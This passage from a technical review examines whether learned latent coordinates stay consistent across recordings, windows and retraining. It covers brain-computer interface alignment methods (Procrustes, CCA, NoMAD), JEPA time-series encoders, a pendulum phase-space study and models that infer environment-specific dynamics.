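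Mudrik and colleagues simulated an image in which a few active pixels moved according to one unknown matrix, which permuted and rescaled them. They recovered the matrix up to reordering and sign changes. They then simulated twelve such matrices, with two in use at each step. They again recovered the sparse coordinates up to reordering and sign, and closely matched all twelve matrices.

The simulated states were sparse by construction, but motor cortex activity may not be. A latent state that moves steadily around a circle has an average penalty of 4/π, or 1.27, however the axes are rotated, so sparsity cannot select axes for it. Even when the states are sparse, a decoder trained on one day can fail on the next if two coordinates swap. With ten coordinates, there are about 3.7 billion combinations of order and sign. Finding the right one is still much easier than finding an unknown rotation,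 because an analyst can match coordinates one by one, for example by comparing the columns of D.

### Alignment through unchanged electrodes

Degenhart, Bishop and colleagues (2020), in *Stabilization of a brain-computer interface via the alignment of low-dimensional spaces*, used factor analysis and aligned the loadings across days. If some electrodes still record the same neurons, their rows of the loading matrix C should match between days after the right rotation, which orthogonal Procrustes can estimate. The analyst then applies that rotation to the new latent states and keeps the old decoder. These electrodes serve the same purpose as Dalla Riva's stationary nodes. Their loadings must span all ten dimensions of a ten-dimensional latent space to determine every axis, and too few such electrodes may remain after a long interval.

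Degenhart and colleagues tested the method in two rhesus monkeys that controlled a cursor through electrodes in motor cortex. The tests covered severe and abrupt instabilities, including lost signals, shifted baselines and altered tuning. The monkeys regained proficient control under the different conditions and over several days. The method does not require information about where the user intends to move the cursor, yet it sometimes outperformed recalibration that used this information. It also worked when the neural activity contained little information about movement direction, because the loadings can be estimated from the electrodes' joint activity alone.

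### Canonical correlation analysis over two years

Gallego and colleagues' method did not require electrodes to keep recording the same neurons. They recorded six monkeys on 137 days, over periods of about 20 to 750 days, while the animals moved a handle from the centre of a workspace to one of up to eight targets. The electrodes recorded from the primary motor cortex, the premotor cortex (which helps to plan movements) or the somatosensory cortex (which receives feedback from the arm).

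The method, *canonical correlation analysis* (CCA), looks for linear combinations of two sets of signals that correlate as strongly as possible. It requires matching time points. Gallego and colleagues therefore kept equal numbers of successful trials for each target, cut them to the same length, and sorted them by target and time. Let L_A and L_B hold the latent states of days A and B, with one column per time point. The alignment has three steps:

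1. Factorise L_Aᵀ = Q_A R_A and L_Bᵀ = Q_B R_B, where the columns of Q_A and Q_B are orthonormal and R_A and R_B are square.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition Q_AᵀQ_B = USVᵀ. The diagonal entries of S are the *canonical correlations*.
3. Set M_A = R_A⁻¹U and M_B = R_B⁻¹V, and convert day B's states to day A's coordinates with L_BᵀM_BM_A⁻¹.

Suppose the days differ only by an invertible matrix T, so L_B = TL_A. Then Q_B = Q_A O for some orthogonal O, every canonical correlation is 1, and step 3 returns L_Aᵀ exactly. Unlike Procrustes alignment, CCA can therefore undo stretching as well as rotation.

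Gallego and colleagues compared the correlations across days with those between two blocks of trials from the same day, averaging over the four leading directions. In the motor cortex of one monkey, the ratio of across-day to same-day correlation was 0.93 after alignment and 0.38 before it. A linear decoder trained on one day's latent states predicted hand velocity from the aligned states of later days almost as well as a decoder trained on the later day. This held for all four motor cortex implants, for up to two years.

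They also trained classifiers to predict the target from premotor activity before the movement began. In an example with eight targets, where chance accuracy was 12.5 per cent, a classifier trained and tested on the same day was right 73 per cent of the time. When classifiers were trained on one day and tested on another, accuracy was 23 per cent with the recorded electrode activity and 54 per cent with aligned latent states. On average, the aligned classifiers came closer to same-day accuracy than in this example.

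Bashford, Rosenthal and colleagues (2024), in *Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable*, extended the combination of PCA and CCA to recordings made over 1,106 and 871 days from two people who imagined reaching for targets. Neither participant moved an arm during the task, so feedback from a moving limb cannot explain the reported stability, but they did follow the same cues each time.

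Movements are less regular outside the laboratory. As *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time* points out, everyday movements often have no clear start or end, and without matched trials no rotation will make the signals correlate.

### Alignment to frozen dynamics

Karpowicz and colleagues developed NoMAD (Nonlinear Manifold Alignment with Dynamics), which does not need matched trials or movement labels on later days. On the first day, they train a recurrent neural network whose internal state evolves over time and predicts both the spikes and the behaviour, then train a decoder on that state.

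On a later day, NoMAD keeps the recurrent network and the decoder fixed. It trains a small *alignment network* to transform the new spike counts before they enter the recurrent network, and also adapts the layers that read in counts and predict firing rates. Training aims to make the new states resemble those of the first day and to predict the new spikes accurately. To match the states, NoMAD approximates each day's set by a normal distribution and minimises the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two distributions, which is zero when their means and covariances agree.

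In the main test, a monkey applied wrist force to move a cursor towards eight targets while 96 electrodes recorded its motor cortex, in 20 sessions over 95 days. On day 95, for example, the original decoder had an R² of 0.59 before alignment. As NoMAD's alignment network trained, the distance between the average trajectories from the decoder's training day and day 95 fell from 16.2 to 7.13 in a three-dimensional projection, and force predictions improved substantially. Karpowicz and colleagues found no noticeable loss of accuracy with NoMAD over three months. NoMAD also did better than an unadjusted decoder, factor analysis with alignment, and an adversarial neural network, in this task and in a reaching task recorded over five weeks. All the methods used the same type of linear decoder. However, NoMAD aligned on entire sessions, including periods of inactivity, while the other two alignment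 methods used only the trials.

| Method | Information that links the days | Differences that alignment can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Degenhart and colleagues | Electrodes that keep their neurons | Rotations and reflections |
| Gallego and colleagues | Trials matched by target and time | Any invertible linear map |
| NoMAD | The distribution of latent states and a fixed model of their dynamics | Whatever the alignment network can represent |

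### Turnover and coordinate ambiguity

Gallego and colleagues' 23 per cent came from a classifier that took its input directly from the electrodes. It had no latent coordinates, so neither rotated latent axes nor any other latent ambiguity can have caused its failure.

Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, provide the algebra behind this point. In their theory, a brain circuit computes with a few latent variables κ, which are weighted sums of the activities r of many neurons, κ = Er. The latent variables are determined only up to an invertible T. If a downstream area needs the quantity s = aᵀκ, it can calculate

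s = aᵀEr = (Eᵀa)ᵀr

Changing coordinates replaces E with TE and a with T⁻ᵀa. The two changes cancel, so the weights on the neurons, Eᵀa, stay the same.

A network can therefore compute with latent variables κ, and other neurons can read out the result, even if no one has identified κ. Dinc and colleagues also prove that, in a broad class of networks, a linear readout can approximate any differentiable function of the latent variables, although this may require one extra latent dimension.

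In further simulations, almost every neuron changed its coding properties while the latent dynamics remained stable. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* describes a related proposal, in which neural activity changes only in directions that don't affect the readout. If the activity changes by Δ and the readout weights are q, the output stays the same whenever qᵀΔ = 0. Neither mechanism keeps an interface working if its electrodes pick up different neurons, because the old weights then apply to the wrong signals.

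A small example with four electrodes helps separate the possible causes of failure. Let x₁ and x₂ be uncorrelated latent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1, and ignore noise. Electrodes 1 and 2 record x₁, electrodes 3 and 4 record x₂, and the encoder averages each pair. The label is initially x₁. The table gives the R² on a later day after one change. In the last column, the analyst refits the latent model and aligns it using only the unchanged electrodes.

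| Change on the later day | Old decoder | Decoder retrained that day | Old decoder after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst refits the model, and its axes turn by 60° | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Electrode 2 picks up a neuron that follows x₂ | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Electrodes 1 and 2 fall silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The label becomes (x₁ + x₂)/√2 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.41 |

Retraining a decoder on later data shows whether it failed because the recordings lost information or for another reason. In *From monkeys to humans*, a study of decoders that predict muscle activity, accuracy declined rapidly with a fixed decoder but held up when the researchers trained a new one for every session. The recordings must therefore still have contained the relevant information.

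However, the old decoder does worse after either a rotation or a neuron replacement, and in both cases either retraining or alignment restores accuracy. In the second row, the encoder never changed, but the new neuron turned its first output from x₁ into (x₁ + x₂)/2. This mixing is specific to the window and has a physical cause. NoMAD's score of 0.59 on day 95 has a similar explanation, since the recurrent network and the decoder came from the first day and only the input was new. Successful alignment therefore shows that the two days differ by a correctable mapping, but not that the model's ambiguity caused the difference.

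Gallego and colleagues checked for turnover in the recorded neurons and for changes in behaviour. For three monkeys, they compared spike shapes and the intervals between spikes to determine whether an electrode still recorded the same neuron, and they attributed much of the change in the recordings to turnover. The monkeys' movements were similar but not identical across days, with an average correlation above 0.77 between hand velocities on different days.

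An experimenter could isolate coordinate ambiguity by splitting one day's trials at random, like the decade's texts in the previous section, and fitting a latent model to each half separately. They would then apply the first half's decoder to the second half without alignment. The neurons and the task would be the same, so any loss of accuracy beyond sampling error would come from the choice of coordinates. Gallego and colleagues divided days into blocks, but they compared the blocks after CCA, which removes differences in coordinates. Repeating the test across days with only the neurons present in both recordings would exclude turnover, although those neurons could still have changed their responses.

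### Agreement produced by the alignment

CCA chooses the directions that agree best, so it finds some correlation even in noise. For two independent sets of m random signals with n time points, the largest canonical correlation is about

2√[(m/n)(1 − m/n)]

when both numbers are large. With ten signals, this is roughly 0.6 for 100 time points and 0.2 for 1,000. Smooth signals need many more time points, because neighbouring values are nearly copies of each other. Dividing by the correlation within a day does not solve the problem, since noise inflates that number too. The accurate predictions of hand velocity are better evidence that Gallego and colleagues found a real relationship, because noise does not predict movement over a long recording.

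Accurate decoding does not show that the whole latent state stayed the same. Two ten-dimensional latent spaces could share only the two components of hand velocity. CCA would then find two canonical correlations of 1, and the old velocity decoder would work perfectly after alignment, even though the other eight dimensions are unrelated.

Gallego and colleagues tested this explanation by simulating neurons that responded only to the recorded movements, with tuning curves fitted separately for each day. CCA partly aligned these simulated populations, but significantly less well than the real ones. Shared movement therefore accounts for some of the agreement, but probably not all of it. Similar behaviour also does not guarantee that CCA will find similar latent dynamics. In earlier simulations that they cite, artificial networks accurately reproduced a monkey's muscle activity, but their latent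 dynamics differed from those in the monkey's brain unless the training constrained the networks further.

In another control, Gallego and colleagues multiplied the latent states in each trial by a cosine wave lasting the length of the trial. Both the canonical correlations and the decoding accuracy fell, so CCA cannot align everything. However, it can undo any invertible linear change, including, as they acknowledge, a real linear change in the brain's dynamics between days.

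*Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* used CCA to align ten-dimensional latent states from pairs of monkeys that made similar reaching movements, and reports that the dynamics were preserved across animals. Two animals have no neurons in common, so high canonical correlations indicate similar activity over time during the task, not a shared set of original coordinates.

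NoMAD's alignment has a different weakness, which the damped oscillator from the earlier sections illustrates. When noise of equal strength drives both of the oscillator's coordinates, its states have the same variance in every direction. Suppose the alignment network rotates all the states of a later day by an angle θ. Rotations commute with the oscillator's transition matrix, so the frozen dynamics still fit. The rotation also leaves the mean and covariance unchanged, and the adaptable layer that predicts firing rates can compensate for it. Every angle therefore satisfies both training goals equally well, but the old decoder's R² is 2cos θ − 1.

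Real neural dynamics are less symmetrical, and starting from a partly correct mapping, as on day 95, makes a large false rotation less likely. Labels can rule it out if an analyst trains one model jointly on several days, with a separate input layer for each day but shared dynamics and a shared decoder p. A coordinate change M on one day would then have to satisfy both MA = AM and pᵀM = pᵀ. For the oscillator, only M = I satisfies both, so a single label with the same meaning across days is enough to fix the phase on every training day. A later day without labels would still need its own input layer, and fitting that layer would reintroduce the unknown angle.

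## One predictive encoder for all windows, tested on synthetic regimes and a filmed pendulum

NoMAD can leave an angle undetermined because each new day gets its own input layer. Researchers can instead train one encoder on windows of every kind and then freeze it, with no separate layer for each day. Its coordinates are still arbitrary, but every window should share them. Two recent experiments, one on synthetic signals and one on videos of a pendulum, provide some evidence on whether this holds for encoders that learn by prediction.

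### Prediction in latent space

A *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA) learns from pairs of windows, an earlier one x and a later one x′. An encoder f turns each window into a latent vector, and a predictor M estimates the later vector from the earlier one. Training minimises the average squared error:

L = E‖M f(x) − f(x′)‖²

The network never reconstructs the recording, so the encoder can discard details that do not improve the prediction. The encoder could also reach zero loss by giving every window the same vector. To prevent this *collapse*, many JEPAs compute f(x′) with a slowly updated copy of the encoder and treat the result as a fixed target.

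Suppose the predictor is a matrix, and replace f with Tf and M with TMT⁻¹. The error for each pair becomes

TMT⁻¹T f(x) − T f(x′) = T[M f(x) − f(x′)]

If T is a rotation or reflection, the error keeps its length, so the loss stays the same. Other transforms generally change the loss. For example, halving every latent vector divides the loss by four without improving the prediction. Only a loss of zero is unchanged by every invertible T, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Social-JEPA*.

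### Regime indicators and the Koopman operator

JEPAs trained on time series often group windows by *dynamical regime*, the kind of process that generated them, although they receive no regime labels. Ruiz-Morales, Vanoost and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation in *Koopman Invariants as Drivers of Emergent Time-Series Clustering in Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*. It relies on the *Koopman operator* K, which takes a function ψ of the current window and returns its expected value in the later window:

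(Kψ)(x) = E[ψ(x′) | x]

K is linear in ψ even when the dynamics are nonlinear, so it has eigenvalues and eigenfunctions. The slow variable from the first section, which keeps 0.9 of its value at each step, is an eigenfunction of the one-step operator with eigenvalue 0.9. An eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1 stays the same on average.

A *regime indicator* χᵢ equals 1 for windows from regime i and 0 for all others. If a series never leaves its regime, its indicators never change, so they are eigenfunctions with eigenvalue 1 and are perfectly predictable.

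For a linear predictor, Ruiz-Morales and colleagues split the loss into two parts:

L = E‖M f(x) − (Kf)(x)‖² + E‖(Kf)(x) − f(x′)‖²

The first part is the predictor's distance from the best possible forecast, and the second is the randomness that no forecast can remove. Both are zero if every latent coordinate is a weighted sum of regime indicators and M leaves those sums unchanged. The encoder then has the form f(x) = Aχ(x), where χ(x) lists all the indicators. Every window from regime i gets the same latent vector, the i-th column of A. A linear probe can identify the regime perfectly for any A with linearly independent columns.

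Such an encoder would retain only the regime. All windows within a regime would have the same latent vector, so a probe for the phase of an oscillation would have an R² of 0 within that regime.

The theorem shows that regime indicators can bring the loss to zero, but not that they are the only functions that can. To prove the converse, Ruiz-Morales and colleagues also assume that M acts as the identity on the latent vectors.

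### The 18-regime experiment

To test the theory, Ruiz-Morales and colleagues generated 10,000 series of 1,024 time steps from each of 18 regimes. The regimes included sinusoids, square waves, a sawtooth, rising and falling trends, sparse pulses, and several autoregressive and moving-average processes. They standardised each series and took one pair of windows from it, each 768 steps long, with the second starting 256 steps after the first. They used 70 per cent of the resulting 180,000 pairs for training, 20 per cent for validation and 10 per cent for testing. The encoder was a four-layer convolutional network with a 32-dimensional output, large enough to represent all 18 indicators.

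They first trained a JEPA with a small nonlinear network as its predictor, then divided the test windows into 18 clusters with K-means, which groups nearby points. *Purity*, the share of windows that belong to the most common regime in their cluster, was 65.48 per cent for the JEPA and 38.81 per cent for an autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing its input. Both models had the same encoder architecture, so the training objective made a large difference on these data.

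The clusters are still far from the theoretical ideal of one point per regime. A small part of the gap is unavoidable, because two regimes are sinusoids that differ only in amplitude, and standardising each series makes them identical. With 18 equally common regimes, this limits purity to about 94 per cent. K-means also depends on distances, which would change if A stretched some directions of the latent space much more than others. A linear probe for the regime would still work in that case, so it would have been a more direct test of the theory.

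The sinusoids also show why the assumption about M matters. One of them completes ten cycles in 1,024 steps, so the 256-step shift between the two windows advances it by two and a half cycles and reverses the sign of the cosine of its phase. If an encoder output this cosine for that sinusoid and zero for every other regime, a predictor that multiplied the output by −1 would have zero loss, but the coordinate would vary within the regime.

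Even an identity predictor would not exclude every such function. For example, the cosine of twice the phase has the same value in both windows, so the identity predicts it perfectly. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that no regime splits into smaller parts that never mix. But with this shift, each sinusoid does split, because its phase alternates between a few fixed values. An encoder trained on these data could then reach zero loss while spreading the windows of one regime over many points. It is unclear whether this contributed to the low purity.

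### What the identity predictor can and cannot select

The theory predicts that M acts as the identity on the learned regime representations. To test this, Ruiz-Morales and colleagues trained a second JEPA with a linear predictor that started as the identity matrix. After training, M was still close to the identity:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Size of M − I relative to M | 2.34% |
| Size of M − Mᵀ relative to M | 2.06% |
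| Average relative change when M acts on a cluster centre | 0.80% |

In a control experiment that started M from random values, training reached a similarly low loss and the clusters were again clearly visible, but the learned M was dense and far from the identity. Ruiz-Morales and colleagues conclude that the loss is the same in every basis, and that starting M at the identity guides the model to a basis people can interpret.

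The algebra does not support the second part of this conclusion. Changing the basis turns M into TMT⁻¹, and if M is the identity,

TIT⁻¹ = I

The identity predictor is therefore the same in every basis, so an encoder with one axis per regime and one that mixes all the regimes across its axes can both use it. If the two encoders differ by a rotation, their losses are equal even when prediction is imperfect. A near-identity M does not show which encoder training produced.

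An identity predictor can make the encoder favour functions that stay constant, such as regime indicators, over functions that change predictably, such as the cosine that reverses its sign. This bias is useful for finding regimes, but it affects the content of the latent space, not the direction of its axes.

It is also unsurprising that M stayed close to the identity, where it started. The encoder and the predictor train together, so the encoder can adapt to an identity predictor and M need not change much. M did not approach the identity from a random start, as it should have if training favoured the identity in general.

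The three measures in the table are also closely connected, because a 32 × 32 matrix that deviates from the identity by 2.34 per cent must be nearly symmetric and have all its eigenvalues within about 0.14 of 1. Ruiz-Morales and colleagues describe 18 dominant eigenvalues near 1, one per regime, and suggest that M may weaken the other directions. Any weakening must have been slight, since a predictor that kept 18 directions and erased the other 14 would deviate from the identity by 88 per cent. The result for the cluster centres is more informative, because M preserved them roughly three times as accurately as an average direction, which it would change by about 2.3 per cent.

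The dense M in the control experiment cannot be the identity in another basis, since the identity is the same in every basis. M may leave the regime directions unchanged and alter the others, with none of these directions aligned with the coordinate axes. In two dimensions, for example, the matrix with 0.5 in every entry leaves (1, 1) unchanged and maps (1, −1) to zero. The encoder may also have learned some functions that change predictably, whose eigenvalues differ from 1. The eigenvalues of M on the subspace that the latent vectors occupy would help distinguish these cases in any basis, but Ruiz-Morales and colleagues report the spectrum only for the M initialized at the identity.

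A predictor that starts from random values can become simple when the data require it. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) studied a JEPA variant that keeps its latent vectors Gaussian and, under certain conditions, recovers the true latent variables up to a rotation. In one simulation, eight latent variables all kept the same fraction ρ of their value from one view to the next, and a linear predictor converged to ρI with a total deviation of 0.011. Like the identity, ρI is the same in every basis, so even this accurate estimate of the dynamics does not determine the axes.

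The experiment by Ruiz-Morales and colleagues still provides evidence that predicting in latent space separates regimes better than reconstruction does. It also shows that a near-identity predictor can have low loss, and that different starting points can produce quite different predictors with similar losses. Within each run, however, a single encoder processed windows from all 18 regimes, so any change of basis would have affected the windows from every regime.

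### A pendulum's state from video

Synthetic regimes test whether an encoder can tell processes apart. In *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics*, Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026) asked whether an encoder could learn the state of a single moving object. They used 1,200 one-second videos of a real pendulum, each with 60 frames reduced to 28 × 28 grey pixels. The pendulum's state consists of its angle θ and angular velocity ω, and the set of all possible states is its *phase space*.

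Their method, DySIB, takes a past window X and a future window Y, each usually two frames long and starting one frame apart. The same network encodes both into latent vectors Z_X and Z_Y, with some random noise. Training minimises

I(X; Z_X) + I(Y; Z_Y) − β I(Z_X; Z_Y)

where I is *mutual information*, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The first two terms penalise keeping too much of the video, and the last rewards latent vectors that predict each other. With β = 100, prediction dominates.

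Mutual information is hard to calculate, so DySIB estimates each term with a bound. For the predictive term, a small network predicts the change from Z_X to Z_Y and assigns a probability to every future in a batch of 1,024. The estimate is high if the true future is much more probable than the others. This objective also discourages collapse, because an encoder that gave every window the same vector would score zero.

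An earlier version of the method trained separate encoders for X and Y. Each encoder could have learned its own coordinates, with the predictor translating between them, so a probe trained on past windows might have failed on future ones. Sharing one encoder removes this window-specific ambiguity.

Martini and colleagues chose the size of the latent space without labels. The estimated mutual information rose until the latent space had two dimensions and the windows had two frames, then levelled off. This agrees with the physics, since one frame shows the pendulum's angle but measuring its velocity takes at least two.

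In the best runs, the latent space closely resembled a polar map of the pendulum's phase space, up to a rotation and a reflection. The angle ran around the origin, and angular velocity increased with distance from it:

z ≈ (ω + c)(cos θ, sin θ)

where c is a constant that keeps the radius positive. Full swings over the top traced loops around the origin, and small oscillations traced loops around the hanging position.

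### Probe errors and random seeds

A linear probe would not be enough in these coordinates. If all angles were equally common at every velocity, ω would be uncorrelated with both latent coordinates, and the best linear probe for ω would have an R² of 0. Martini and colleagues therefore used two nonlinear probes on the frozen encoder. One passed the latent vector through 512 fixed random functions and trained only a final linear layer, and the other was a small neural network with two hidden layers. The probes predicted cos θ and sin θ instead of the angle itself to avoid a jump at 360 degrees.

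A shared rotation does not harm either type of probe. The probe that uses random functions draws their weights equally from all directions, so its expected accuracy is the same for every orientation of the latent space. The neural network can absorb the rotation into its first layer.

The probes recovered the angle accurately once the encoder had trained on about four to eight videos, but recovering the velocity took about 256. The map as a whole was still distorted with 64 videos, began to show the polar structure with 256, and closely matched the phase space with 1,000. A nonlinear probe can read the angle from a distorted map as long as different angles do not overlap, so a low probe error does not guarantee that the geometry is right.

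These results come from the best of ten training runs for each setting. Martini and colleagues selected the run with the highest estimated mutual information on the 200 test videos, the same videos they used to measure the probe errors. The selection used no labels, but it hides considerable variation between runs. The table gives the angle error over ten runs for encoders trained on 1,000 videos.

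| Latent dimensions | Probe | Lowest error | Mean error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Random functions | 1.62° | 15.79° | 14.79° |
| 2 | Small neural network | 0.28° | 13.49° | 16.14° |
| 8 | Random functions | 0.17° | 0.20° | 0.03° |
| 8 | Small neural network | 0.20° | 0.23° | 0.03° |

With two latent dimensions, some runs evidently produced a poor encoder, even though the objective, architecture and data were the same. With eight dimensions, every run gave accurate angles. The latent vectors still lay close to a two-dimensional surface, so the extra dimensions seem to have made training more reliable without adding new state variables.

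The probes worked on videos that the encoder had not seen in training, so they transferred to new windows from the same frozen encoder. This test is fairly easy because the pendulum did not change between videos. It does not show whether the coordinates would stay fixed if, for example, the pendulum's length changed.

### Gauge freedom in DySIB

Martini and colleagues call this ambiguity gauge freedom. Any smooth invertible change of the latent variables leaves their mutual information the same. The compression terms pull the latent vectors towards a standard normal distribution, which sets their overall scale and centre but leaves many equivalent coordinate systems. Martini and colleagues write that two runs that differ only in their random seed may therefore represent the same dynamics in coordinates that look very different.

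This argument applies to the exact mutual information, but DySIB maximises an estimate of it. The estimate assumes that the future vector equals the past vector plus a predictable change and Gaussian noise that is independent in each coordinate. A nonlinear change of coordinates can violate that assumption and lower the estimate. Even a rotation can do so if the noise is stronger along one axis than the other. The choice of coordinates may therefore be less ambiguous in practice than in theory, which could partly explain why the latent space resembles the textbook diagram so closely, a resemblance that Martini and colleagues call unexpected.

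The normal distribution is also an awkward target for a pendulum. The pendulum's phase space is a cylinder, which maps onto a plane as a ring with an empty centre, where a normal distribution would be densest. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) warns that a target with the wrong geometry can force an encoder to distort the latent space. DySIB gives the compression terms little weight, which may have limited the distortion.

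A canonical form would make separately trained encoders comparable, but Martini and colleagues did not construct one. They relied on the probes instead, since accurate readings of θ and ω show that the encoder has captured the state, whatever coordinates it uses. This check is impossible when nobody knows the right physical variables. For such cases, they suggest testing forecasts under new conditions, checking internal consistency, or comparing the results with equations fitted to the latent variables. They also propose a possible canonical form, obtained by diagonalising the linear part of the latent transition and sorting its eigenvalues. This would give normal-mode coordinates, like the modal form of a linear system. They did not test the idea and leave open whether it would be sufficient.

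Sorting the eigenvalues would not fix the axes for the pendulum, at least near the hanging position. Small oscillations take about 1.16 seconds, or 70 frames, so the linear part has a single complex pair of eigenvalues that turns the state by about 5 degrees per frame. A single pair leaves nothing to sort, and its phase remains arbitrary. Near the upright position, a frictionless pendulum has two real eigenvalues, about 1.09 and 0.91, whose directions would fix the axes up to scale and sign. Even then, coordinates that agree near one position could curve differently elsewhere.

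### Retraining the encoder

Suppose retraining DySIB produces the same latent space rotated by 40 degrees. An ideal angle probe from the first encoder would be wrong by 40 degrees on every window, but the velocity probe would still be exact because rotation does not change the distance from the origin. If the new map were also stretched or bent, both probes could fail.

To measure how closely separately trained JEPAs agree, Zhang and colleagues trained image encoders on different views of the same objects and fitted a matrix W that converts one encoder's vectors into the other's. On smallNORB, a set of photographs of toys, W explained 89 per cent of the variance in new image pairs. For ImageNet photographs, they report 87 per cent when comparing views but only 49 per cent when comparing training methods. W still explained 62 per cent on smallNORB after they shuffled the pixels, so part of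 the agreement does not depend on recognising objects. An analyst can use W to convert a linear probe from one encoder to the other, but no more accurately than W converts the vectors.

W is easier to estimate here than in a brain-computer interface, where the neurons recorded on Monday cannot be recorded again on Friday. An analyst who has kept both encoders can run them on the same windows to get as many matched pairs as needed. A probe that works across windows within one frozen encoder may fail after retraining, but one conversion or one new probe should be enough for all the windows.

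## Models that infer separate dynamics for each window

If a pendulum's length changes between recordings, one transition rule can't describe every window. Researchers can train a single network to infer a vector c from each window and use it to set that window's transition rule, which avoids refitting the model. The encoder is then the same frozen function for every window, but its axes may still differ between windows.

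### How a change of axes can depend on the window

Suppose that the transition rule F and the decoder g, which turns the latent state z into the recording y, both depend on c:

z(t+1) = F(z(t); c)

y(t) = g(z(t); c) + noise

Now choose an invertible matrix T(c) for every value of c, and define new coordinates z̃ = T(c)z. The same model becomes

z̃(t+1) = T(c) F(T(c)⁻¹z̃(t); c)

y(t) = g(T(c)⁻¹z̃(t); c) + noise

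Both right-hand sides are again functions of the latent state and c, so a flexible network can represent them, and every prediction stays the same. The encoder computes c from the window, so it can also multiply its output by T(c) and still be a single function of the window. Freezing the encoder fixes how the axes depend on c, but they can still differ from one c to another.

A conditional model of the slow and fast variables from the first section could use the original matrices when c = 0 and the version rotated by 45 degrees when c = 1, even if the system is the same in both cases. A probe that recovers the slow variable exactly in windows with c = 0 would then have an R² of only 0.41 in windows with c = 1.

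Many such models assume that the first latent state in each window has a standard normal distribution. This rules out stretching the latent space but allows a different rotation for each c. A neural network's outputs often vary smoothly with its inputs, so windows with similar values of c may well get similar axes, although the prediction loss does not require this.

### A decoder common to all windows

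The solution is to keep c out of the decoder. Suppose that g depends only on z and is *injective*, meaning that different states always give different noise-free recordings. If a second model with decoder ĝ and states ẑ matches those recordings in every window, then ĝ(ẑ) = g(z), and therefore

ẑ = ĝ⁻¹(g(z)) = h(z)

The function h does not depend on c, so all windows share the same ambiguity, no matter how much their transition rules differ. For a linear decoder C with independent columns, this is the condition CM = C from the first section, which forces M to be the identity regardless of the dynamics.

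A linear probe can still fail under a shared h if h is curved and the windows cover different ranges of the state. For example, let ẑ = eᶻ. In a window where z stays close to 0, the approximation z ≈ ẑ − 1 works well. In a window where z varies between 0.9 and 1.1, the same probe predicts values between 1.46 and 2.00. This failure looks like one caused by different coordinate changes, even though both windows share the same one.

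Sometimes the decoder has to change between windows, for instance because the lighting of a video changes. Limiting how c enters the decoder then limits the ambiguity. If c only multiplies the recording by a brightness b(c), so that y = b(c)Cz, and C has independent columns, the axes can differ between windows only by a scale factor. If c can change every entry of C, the full ambiguity returns.

### Theorems for changing dynamics

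A common decoder makes h the same for all windows, and further assumptions can restrict its shape. In *On the identifiability of switching dynamical systems*, Balsells-Rodas, Wang and Li (2024) studied models that switch between a limited number of transition rules according to a Markov chain. They proved that the latent states are identifiable up to an affine map (a linear map plus a constant). This is enough for a linear probe with an intercept, which can absorb both the linear map and the constant.

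*Identifying latent state transitions in non-linear dynamical systems* (Hızlı et al., 2025) also identifies the transition function. It treats the noise driving the state as an additional latent variable whose distribution depends on a known environment label. According to *Meta-iLaD* (Ye, Piya et al., 2026), the method needs one noise variable per state coordinate, and each may influence only its own coordinate. A physical parameter such as gravity doesn't fit this description well, because it can affect several coordinates at once and stays constant within a window.

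Ye and colleagues ask what a model can recover at three levels: the state z, the environment variable c and the dynamics function F. Their method uses no environment labels. It infers c from *context sequences*, other recordings made in the same environment, and uses it to predict a *query sequence*:

1. An encoder processes each context sequence, and the model averages the outputs to obtain a mean and a variance for every entry of c.
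2. Another encoder infers the initial state from the first few frames of the query sequence.
3. A neural network that takes c as an input gives the rate of change of the state, and a numerical solver uses it to compute the later states.
4. A decoder without access to c turns those states into frames.

Training rewards accurate query frames across many environments. It also penalises any difference between the c inferred from the context alone and the c inferred after adding the query sequence. Ye and colleagues call this *meta-learning* because the network learns to adapt to a new environment from a few examples without retraining.

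They prove that c is identifiable up to reordering, rescaling and shifting its entries. The proof assumes that different pairs of initial state and c produce different noise-free recordings. It also assumes that the environments vary enough, which for d environment variables means at least 2d + 1 context sets whose means and variances differ in a suitably independent way.

The argument uses the Gaussian form of the distribution of c. Comparing the log-density across context sets shows that each true entry cᵢ and its square must both be linear functions of the learned entries ĉⱼ and their squares, plus constants. If c₁ were equal to ĉ₁ + ĉ₂, for example, c₁² would contain the product 2ĉ₁ĉ₂, which no such function can produce. Each true entry must therefore depend on just one learned entry.

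The theorem identifies the state up to reordering and a separate invertible function of each coordinate. Combining the two results identifies F up to the same kinds of change. Recovering individual coordinates this way is less useful for a linear probe than recovering the state up to an affine map, because the invertible functions may be nonlinear, like eᶻ above.

The theorem for the state also assumes that the state's coordinates are independent given the previous state and the context. This assumption is doubtful for CartPole, a test system in which a pole balances on a moving cart. Once the previous state is known, the only uncertainty about the next state in the model comes from c. In CartPole, c is a single force that accelerates both the cart and the pole, so their coordinates vary together. The shared decoder and the form of the dynamics may therefore explain good recovery on CartPole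 better than this theorem does.

### How well Meta-iLaD recovers states and environments

Ye and colleagues tested the method on simulated videos of a driven pendulum with natural frequency and damping that varied across environments, CartPole with varying force, and a double pendulum with varying gravity. They scored recovery by the average correlation between each true coordinate and the learned coordinate matched to it. The table compares Meta-iLaD with IDF, their own implementation of the method by Hızlı and colleagues, at forecasting a sequence from its first frames.

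| System | Method | Mean squared error of forecast | Correlation for z | Correlation for c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Meta-iLaD | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Pendulum | IDF | 12.6 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| CartPole | Meta-iLaD | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| CartPole | IDF | 1.52 | 0.97 | 0.16 |
| Double pendulum | Meta-iLaD | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Double pendulum | IDF | 1.61 | 0.94 | 0.08 |

When IDF had access to the whole pendulum sequence, its correlation was 0.98 for the current state z but only 0.04 for the environment variable c. A model can therefore represent the current state well without recovering the environment variable, but this failure becomes apparent when it has to forecast.

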